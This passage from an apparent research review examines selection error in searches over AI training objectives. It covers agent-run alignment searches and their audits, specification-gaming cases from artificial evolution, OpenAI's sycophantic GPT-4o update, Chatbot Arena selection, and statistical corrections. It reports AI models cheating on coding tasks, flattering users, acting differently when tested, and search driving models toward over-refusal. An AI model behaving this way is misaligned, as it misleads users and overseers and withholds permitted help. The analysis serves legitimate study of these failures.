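| Untrained model | 0 | 1.011 |
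| Best accepted method | 21.6 | 1.047 |
| Highest-scoring rejected method | 48.0 | 1.871 |

If the search had used only the safety score, it would have selected the model that refuses far more harmless requests. Of the 73 methods that Chen and colleagues rejected, 69 failed the refusal check. Selection also pushed both winners as far towards refusal as the check allowed. The accepted winner refused slightly more than the untrained model and was exactly at the limit, and the winner of the search with the larger model was within the same kind of limit by 0.001.

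*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a milder version of the same problem in an industrial system. Showing the agent several metrics, explaining why each mattered and having people review the work between runs all reduced its excessive focus on one metric. The problem remained because the search still optimized a single target and the agent never checked whether that target was the right one.

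### Audit scores along the leaderboard

A stronger search usually ends with a higher-scoring method. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, and their results bear directly on whether the true value rises with the score. For two failures, they ranked the methods that had passed the capability tests and scored above zero, then ran 100 Petri audits on each of four methods. Lower audit ratings indicate safer behavior.

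| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Audit ratings improved as benchmark scores rose, but almost all of the improvement came by the middle of the leaderboard. From there to the top, the prompt injection rating improved by only 0.4 points, and the deception rating got slightly worse, though within the margin of error. The ratings show no sign of the collapse seen in the worked case with the −5 policy.

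A method picked at random from the leaderboard would on average rank near the middle, so picking the winner instead gained little on these audits. The search still helped, because later methods built on earlier ones, and methods in the middle of the leaderboard had already benefited from this.

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the flattening: the search may have learned all it can from the benchmarks, the small models may be near their limit, or the gains may be continuing too slowly to show up across eight methods. The curve would look similar if the evaluator had begun to reward its own errors, as long as the new methods were no worse than the old ones.

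### Freeing the objective or the data

Chen and colleagues also reran the sycophancy search with restrictions on what agents could change, to separate the objective from the rest of the method. Two runs allowed only the supervised fine-tuning objective, which trains a model to imitate the answers in its training data. One run limited agents to existing public data, and the other let them use any data they could build without a stronger model.

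A third run kept the free choice of data and added one term to the objective, based on the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. In one form of this idea, the copy sees a question without the user's opinion, while the trained model sees it with the opinion. Training then reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \text{question and opinion}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{question})\big)$$

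where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ the frozen copy. The result is a model whose answers depend less on what the user believes.

| What agents could change | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 6.0% |
| Any data | 4.5% |
| Any data, plus the KL term | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

Giving agents freedom over the data did not improve results, but a single addition to the objective quadrupled the best score. When every restriction was lifted, agents mostly built a less sycophantic teacher by altering the model's internal activity, then trained the model towards that teacher's answers.

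This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of objective matters in such a search, though it comes from one run per condition, on one failure and one model. It cannot show whether a wider choice of objectives also makes exploitation more likely, because Chen and colleagues did not apply the hidden benchmark or the Petri audit to the restricted runs. The larger gains did extend to the hardest scored benchmark, where the share of the gap closed rose from about 1% with imitation alone to 33% with no restrictions. That would be surprising if the agents had found a trick that worked only on the easiest test.

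### How independent the held-out checks were

The August study is the strongest evidence that a long search for objectives need not end in exploitation, so its checks matter. A hidden benchmark had to test the same cause of a failure as the scored ones, in a different domain, scenario or format. This is a sensible test of whether a method generalizes, but the hidden benchmark is likely to share the scored ones' assumptions about what the failure is. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden questions came from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing.

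In the prompt-injection test, the method that did so badly on two other benchmarks closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study kept hidden. On the scored benchmark and the hidden one alone, it would have seemed to generalize. One successful hidden test therefore can't establish that a method generalizes, although ten successes out of ten are much harder to explain by coincidence.

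The trials on larger models add less evidence than they seem to. Chen and colleagues used scores on the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to try, then measured the larger model on the same benchmark. They did not use Petri to choose the method, so the Petri audits are a cleaner test. But they wrote Petri's instructions to elicit the behaviour that the benchmarks measure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted the conversations and judged them. A mistake common to Claude models could affect the agents, the monitor and the judge at once. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its own pre-release audits did not detect serious misalignment that it later found in its models.

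The tests of general ability were also weak. All ten winners scored lower than their untrained models on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and five of them dropped by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic nevertheless summarized the methods as improving the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities. The evaluator accepted these methods because it rejected only drops too large to be noise, and with 200 questions that threshold was roughly 11 to 13 points. If training had no effect on this skill, the chance of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand. The winning methods probably did sacrifice some ability, but the evaluator's test was too imprecise to detect the loss.

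Chen and colleagues' most realistic trial had no held-out evaluator of this kind, because the agents were optimizing the same Petri score used to measure the safety gap. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of that gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents could change only the training data, so the trial is not evidence about searching for objectives.

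### Research that people judge badly

Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research does not have measurable results. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how strongly a good result on an honesty test indicates that a model will be honest in use.

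Their argument applies even if no agent deliberately sabotages research. If people train agents by approving work that looks correct, the errors that survive will be those that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose the work contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Five obvious errors and nine subtle ones remain, so the proportion of errors that are subtle rises from 9% to 64%.

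In this example, review still cuts the total from 110 errors to 14, so concentration alone does not make the research worse. It becomes dangerous if the agents learn from approval to make more of the subtle errors, or if people take the lack of visible errors as proof that none remain, and Bowkis and colleagues expect both to happen.

They also argue that people will combine the results badly. If ten papers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce far more papers than people can check. In most fields, later experiments would expose the mistake, but in alignment the first clear sign might be the behaviour of a dangerous system already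 in use.

Bowkis and colleagues do not measure any of these effects. They cite current models that make false claims or try to cheat, including Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. These cases show that agents make serious errors, but Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of those errors are easy to catch. The claim that more optimization makes the remaining errors harder to find is still a prediction.

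Chen and colleagues reply that in their study an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. That answers the concern about reviewing individual methods. But people still had to choose which benchmarks represent deception or prompt injection and which hidden test would count as independent, and the InjecAgent result shows how easily the second choice can go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to take over these decisions too. An error in a metric designed by an agent would then affect every later search that optimized that metric.

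## Cases from artificial evolution and from deployed products

Researchers in artificial evolution dealt with flawed metrics long before AI agents could design metrics. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, such as robot bodies or computer programs, with a formula called a fitness function. It copies the best scorers with random changes, scores the copies, and repeats the process for many generations. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 anecdotes about experiments that surprised the people running them, and think the most common surprise is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss similar cases from a list of about 60, including several from reinforcement learning.

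### Exploiting a fixed score

The first three cases in this table come from Lehman and colleagues, and the last two from Krakovna and colleagues.

| Task | Score | What scored highly | What the score missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping, for a simulated creature | Greatest height of the centre of gravity | A tall tower that never moved | Whether the creature left the ground |
| Repairing a program that sorts numbers | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Whether the output contained the numbers |
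| Braking an aircraft on a carrier | Low stress on the aircraft and pilot | A force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero | Forces too large for the computer to store |
| Stacking a red block on a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | Flipping the red block over | Whether it was on the blue block |
| Grasping an object with a simulated hand | Approval from people watching | A hand hovering between the camera and the object | Whether the hand held anything |

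In each case the score stayed fixed while a search over bodies, programs or policies exploited it. Nobody searched over objectives, so these cases are evidence about evaluators in general. They show that a simple, sensible-looking measure can have a flaw, and that even random changes followed by selection can find it.

The researchers revised their objectives by hand when they saw a score fail. Peter Krcah's first score for jumping usually worked, producing creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. To rule out the towers that occasionally evolved instead, Krcah changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some scores then rose almost tenfold. The creatures with these scores were long poles with a few large blocks on top, which kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air. The correction had fixed one flaw in the score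 but introduced another, which Krcah discovered by watching the creatures move.

GenProg, the system that produced the empty list, needed similar corrections. In another experiment, it scored each program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every program received a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs in all the GenProg cases. Such corrections depend on someone noticing the failure, which is easy when a creature topples over or a program is plainly still broken.

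Charles Ofria studied small programs that copy themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat at first, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

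Ofria then made the test inputs match those in the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. Højmark and colleagues found language models whose behaviour depended on what they believed a grader wanted, but selection alone made Ofria's programs behave differently under test, without any such beliefs.

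Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so correct objectives matter more as algorithms improve. The anecdotes only partly support this. Ofria's programs took time to evolve a way around the test. The researcher working on aircraft brakes also expected to need many generations, but the brakes reached nearly perfect scores almost immediately, so a somewhat shorter search would not have avoided that flaw.

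Neither collection can show how often searches fail, because the stories were chosen for their outcomes. Lehman and colleagues, for example, asked for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits". Calculating a failure rate would require the number of searches the field has run, which nobody knows, and the number of failures, which is also unknown because a collection leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. The collections therefore cannot be used to test whether stronger search does more harm, since that would require separate failure rates for weak and strong searches.

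### Inherited goals in a simulated world

People wrote the scores in all these cases. In *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman let the goals that guided learning evolve as well. Their simulated animals lived on a grid with plants to eat, trees for shelter, walls, and carnivores. Each animal had two small neural networks. An action network chose its moves and learned from experience. An evaluation network turned what the animal sensed into one number, $E$, for how good its situation was. The evaluation network came from the animal's parents and stayed fixed for life. The reward at each step was the change in this number:

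$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is what the animal senses at step $t$. The animal learns to approach nearby plants if its evaluation network assigns them a high value. If the value is low, it learns to avoid this food and will probably starve. Animals with useful goals should therefore leave more offspring, which inherit those goals with small mutations.

In this search, an animal's goals spread if it survived and reproduced. No one wrote an outer score, whereas the search by Singh, Lewis and Barto counted fed steps. There was no designer's goal to misrepresent, so the remaining question is whether the inherited goals helped the animals survive.

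Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution clearly outlived the others, but they gave no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps. They also tried replacing the neural networks with short lists of rules that could learn in a similar way. These are the average numbers of steps before the whole population died:

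| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and inheritance | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Inheritance only | 837 | 1,013 |

Adding inheritance to learning lengthened survival by 6% with neural networks and 11% with rules. The true benefit is probably larger, because more of the populations with inheritance were still alive when the trials stopped.

This suggests that the evolved goals helped, but offspring inherited the action network's starting weights along with the evaluation network, so better instincts may explain part of the gain. Animals that moved at random lived 864 steps on average, and animals that learned without inheritance lived about 150 steps longer. The goals of those learners were presumably random, so long survival is weak evidence that an animal had a good goal. A cleaner test would let offspring inherit only the evaluation network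 and start with random behaviour.

An inner goal can also work against the outer score. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that could decide when to mate and learned from a hand-written reward based on energy. The agents lost interest in mating, so learning counteracted evolution, even though an energy reward seems reasonable for an animal that needs food. Adding a reward for mating solved the problem. Selection by number of offspring could in principle have rejected the original reward, because it harmed reproduction directly.

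### Game rewards evolved to win matches

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues evolved rewards on a much larger scale in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). They trained 30 agents in the video game Quake III Arena to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. A match lasts five minutes, or 4,500 actions per agent. An agent trained against copies of itself learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the match result.

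Each of the 30 agents had its own reward function, with a separate weight for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or letting the other team score. An outer search used match results to estimate which agents were likely to beat which. It replaced a weaker agent's policy, reward weights and training settings with a stronger one's, and occasionally raised or lowered a copied value by 20%.

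The weights changed considerably over about 450,000 training games. Early on, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. Later it shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Towards the end of training, the agents also spent more time defending their base.

The outer search had limited freedom because Jaderberg and colleagues decided in advance which events should bring rewards and which should bring penalties, and 20% adjustments can never turn one into the other. The search could find a better balance between sensible incentives, but it could not produce a reward for conceding a capture.

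To see whether evolving the weights helped, Jaderberg and colleagues trained two otherwise identical populations of agents, one with evolved weights and one with Quake's standard points. In a version of the game without opponents, which neither population had trained on, pairs with evolved weights averaged 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for pairs with the standard points. The full system, which also had a more elaborate memory, beat experienced human players on maps that were new to both sides, with pairs of agents capturing an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people.

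These results are good evidence that the evolved rewards helped raise the outer score. The weights alone would not have shown this, because the most useful values apparently changed as the agents improved. But no experiment trained a new agent from scratch on the final weights, as Eureka does with each candidate reward. Since agents copied rewards and policies together, a mediocre reward could have spread because it came with a strong policy.

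Winning is the purpose of a match, so the outer score had no obvious flaw, but it measured success only against other agents in the same population. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours, the testers could win consistently by mapping and avoiding the agents' usual routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. Agents that always trained on varied maps had little chance to exploit each other's routes, so training results were unlikely to expose the weakness. The weakness may have come from policy training, so it is not clear evidence of a flaw in the evolved rewards.

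If the aim was good strategy rather than victory, the agents' wins overstate their success somewhat. They hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48% for people, and reacted in about half the time. Reducing their accuracy to the human level lowered their win rate, but they still won more often than human players.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot has no equivalent of a final match score, so its developers rely on several imperfect measures. In April 2025 these measures led OpenAI to release a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

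OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The signals and their relative weights form the objective, and OpenAI regularly experiments with new signals, which is a form of objective search by hand. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests before OpenAI combined them.

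OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

$$\text{honest} = 0.8 - 0.4w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

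The honest answer receives more reward as long as $w$ is below about 0.29. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher. A modest change in weights can therefore reverse which behaviour the objective rewards.

The new model did well in offline tests on fixed sets of questions, and the small share of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the model.

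The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later acknowledged that the testers had picked up on a "blind spot" in its other evaluations.

The training signal and the evaluation also overlapped. According to OpenAI's description of its release process, it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better on a test based on ratings. OpenAI does not draw this connection, so it is an inference. A thumbs-up also records a reaction to a single answer. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),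 OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI documents the new reward signal, the favourable tests, the testers' unease and the decision to release. It is less certain about the cause, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying only that each change "may have played a part". It also does not say how many combinations of reward signals it tried. The case shows that a changed objective passed a flawed evaluation and reached a major product, but not that a longer search made this more likely, because a single unlucky change could have had the same result.

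This case is also a poor basis for calculating a failure rate. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It published a detailed explanation of this one because it went wrong, and less noticeable faults in the others could have escaped attention.

### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's news feed is an earlier example of a company adjusting an objective to increase engagement. The feed ranks posts by a score that depends partly on how people respond to them. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported on internal documents showing that, from 2017, the score treated an emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five times as valuable as a like. The theory was that posts with many reactions kept people engaged, which was central to Facebook's business.

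In this case, the ranking score is the objective and engagement is the evaluator. Ignoring the rest of the formula, a post with 100 likes would score 100, while a post with 30 angry reactions would score 150. A Facebook employee warned that the change could raise the ratio of controversial to agreeable content and enable spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

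Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the *Washington Post*'s headline for singling out anger, since all five reactions had the same weight, and describes the consequences as unintended. The criticism is fair about the formula, but equal weights can still promote anger if posts that make people angry attract more reactions than posts that please them.

*Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement. This makes the case a weaker example of too much optimization. If engagement was the same with or without the extra weight, a search that compared weights by engagement would not have favored the higher one. Facebook may have adopted a plausible theory that was wrong, or the weight may have mattered more in 2017 than it did later.

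The weights and the internal warnings are well documented. It is harder to tell how much anger or misinformation the weights caused, because the ranking also depended on other signals and people share angry posts for many reasons.

### Choosing among private models by public vote

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and companies advertise high rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and could publish only the best. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Including a separate leaderboard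 for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

In this case, developers selected among trained models, with human votes as the evaluator. The models may have differed in their reward functions, data or other settings, and the companies have not said which. The case is therefore direct evidence about the last step of an outer search, where developers pick a winner, but not about how the search generated its candidates.

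To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both pairs, and for the identical copies they were roughly 20 points either way. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, considers the difference between the copies ordinary statistical noise.

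However, noise produces the optimizer's curse. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high on average. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of votes against the other model, a small advantage that can still move it up several places.

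The size of the effect is in dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also gives inconsistent results for a simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that the spread of quality in the simulation and the resulting gain were both arbitrary. It estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each inflates the best score by about 11 points, and that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive after release. It also said that any company could test private models, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

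New votes correct for luck, as Arena argues, but not for a bias that the voters share. If users tend to prefer flattering answers, as they apparently sometimes did with GPT-4o, the most flattering of 27 models will keep its advantage however many people vote. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, made a different objection to Arena's first response. He said companies could still choose their highest scorer and quietly withdraw the rest, which encouraged them to game the ranking and hid information about how well they were really doing.

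Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on leaderboard data improves a model in general. They trained three versions of a model with different shares of this data. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard, with a language model as judge, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of leaderboard data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
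| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains do not generalize. But a model can become better at conversation without learning more facts, so MMLU alone cannot show whether the improvement was real. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes and does not represent the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also trained models on the data, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when companies only use votes to choose between models.

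Unlike the collections of evolution anecdotes, this study counted private models systematically, whether or not they had turned out badly. The counts can show that some companies selected from many more candidates than others, but not how often they chose a worse model as a result. Measuring that would require comparing the published models with the withdrawn ones on another test, and the companies have kept the withdrawn ones private.

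## Methods for limiting selection error

Chatbot Arena corrects a lucky score by collecting more votes after a model's release. An objective search can do the same by retraining with the winning reward function on fresh seeds, but this requires several more full training runs. A statistical correction takes less compute. Other methods change how an agent uses the winning reward function or how the search selects it.

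### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". It combines each score with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth. If true values and errors are normal and independent, the corrected score of candidate $i$ follows the earlier rule for normal errors, extended to a nonzero average and to scores that differ in reliability:

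$$\hat{G}_i = \mu + \alpha_i (F_i - \mu), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_i^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value of all candidates, $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of their true values and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the error in this candidate's score. If the two variances are equal, $\alpha_i$ is 1/2 and the correction halves the score's distance from the average. In the earlier example, it turns the best-of-100 mean score of 3.55 into the mean true value of 1.77.

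When all scores are equally noisy, the correction moves each one the same proportion of the way towards the average, so their order stays the same. The designers get the same policy, with a better forecast of how well it will do.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best choice. A comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a post about Smith and Winkler's result, describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first box is labeled 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of them is 60.

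The nine noisy labels average 48.6, with a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. So $\alpha$ is about 0.07, and the corrected estimate for the top box is

$$48.6 + 0.07 \times (60 - 48.6) \approx 49.4$$

This is less than 50, so the exact box is the better choice. The nine noisy boxes actually held 45 coins each. Similarly, a reward function that averaged 70% success over ten training runs may be better than one that reached 75% in its only run. Another comment on the post recommends taking extra measurements of the apparent leaders, then penalizing any remaining uncertainty.

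*Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers randomized experiments, estimates the spread of true values from the scores themselves, as in the box example. This works best with many options whose true values plausibly come from one common distribution. With few options the estimate is unreliable, and the correction can lower an option's score too much if that option really is far better than the rest. This problem may be common in objective search. In the button-press round, for example, there were eight candidates, with success rates from 0% to 89%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor to make the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

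*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that correcting scores on language-model leaderboards reduces the inflation in the winner's score, but models half a percentage point apart remain hard to rank.

In principle, the formula also covers an evaluator's lasting errors, since it needs only their variance. Retraining with fresh seeds measures only the variance due to luck, so to estimate the variance of lasting errors, developers need a better measure of the goal for at least a sample of candidates, such as human ratings of robot videos. Even then, a normal distribution models rare, large errors poorly. In the blind-spot example, halving the bad policy's score of 10 gives an estimate of 5, but its true value is −5.

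### Treating the chosen reward as evidence

Booth and colleagues saw their experts' mistakes as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of the designer's goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, who introduced the method, assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the worlds used for testing:

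$$P(\hat{R} \mid G) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G(A(\hat{R}))\big)$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the chosen reward function, $G$ is a goal the designer may have intended, and $G(A(\hat{R}))$ is the value under $G$ of the behaviour that $\hat{R}$ produces in the test worlds. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible goal, given the designer's choice.

The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. The test maps contain no lava, so the designer forgets to penalize it. A reward function with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the designer's choice is no evidence of how lava should be valued.

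As an invented example, suppose that reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step on dirt subtracts 1. One route takes three dirt steps and crosses one lava cell, while a detour takes eight dirt steps. Three possible values for the lava cell fit the designer's choice equally well.

| Value of the lava cell | Route through lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −13 | 2 |
| 0 (as written) | 7 | 2 |
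| 20 | 27 | 2 |
| Average of the three | 7 | 2 |
| Worst of the three | −13 | 2 |

A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava, and so does one that accounts for uncertainty about the reward by maximizing the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case, which favours the detour. The same rule would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so they suggest the robot could ask the designer instead.

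"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in grid worlds. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, because the robot cautiously went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

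In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

In an objective search, this approach could help when a reward function is used in a new environment. Metoyer's reset action, for example, did not exist during the search, so the choice of reward function was no evidence that resetting was good. A cautious agent might have avoided it, though nobody has tested this.

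The main assumption is less secure, because the method treats the chosen reward function as evidence about $G$, while an objective search chooses the one with the highest $F$. If the button test gives a full score to an arm that hammers the panel, the method will infer that the designer wants hammering. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors by the designer to future work. Human designers do not always satisfy the assumption either. In Booth and colleagues' study, 5 of 30 experts submitted reward functions that failed even in the easiest layouts.

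The method also requires the set of candidate goals to include the true goal or something close to it, and in the experiments, all the candidates were weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidate goals for which Bayesian inference is feasible, but still assumes that the designer chose well for the training world.

### Limiting what the search learns from the evaluator

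Each score gives the search some information about the test data, which an adaptive search can use to choose what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables for each example and assigned labels by coin flip, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. An analyst then chose variables that correlated with the labels in both the training set and the holdout set, each of which had 10,000 examples. A classifier built from 500 of these variables scored over 63% on both sets. Because the analyst had used the holdout set to choose the variables, it was no longer an independent check.

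Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and the program computes the answer on both sets.
2. If the answers differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the program returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the two sets agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
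4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true population average, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the experiment, it prevented overfitting to the holdout, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. When 20 of the variables did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs used looser settings than the proof requires.

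A search for a single winner can use a simpler rule. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, the best score can improve only about 100 times, however many entries a competitor submits, which limits what the competitor can learn from the feedback. The error in the best score grows at most with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of that number.

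Blum and Hardt demonstrated the difference with an attack. The attacker submits random answers, keeps those that score above 50% on the hidden labels, and combines them by majority vote, which adds up their small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the combined answer should score about 61% on those labels, but it is still a random guess on any others. The Ladder's score stayed within the range expected for the luckiest of the random submissions, even after Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to it.

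Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions using the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed. This shows that the Ladder withholds little useful information, but not that it prevents overfitting in practice, because there was little overfitting in the original competition.

The Ladder protects less well when one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine AI agents that share their findings, like those in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, would resemble one participant with nine accounts unless a single Ladder covered all their submissions.

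In a search for a reward function, the test episodes would serve as the holdout, and the language model would be told only whether its latest reward function had clearly beaten the best so far. It would not receive the detailed reports that Eureka and RDA use to revise reward functions. Bertran and colleagues' agents did at least as well with such limited feedback, but they were not designing rewards for robots.

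Both methods only keep the reported score close to the average the same evaluator would give on fresh data, so neither corrects the evaluator's blind spots. If an exploit raised the score by more than the margin, the Ladder would report the higher score.

### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilization makes selection less strict. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for AI agents choosing actions, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. The agent starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

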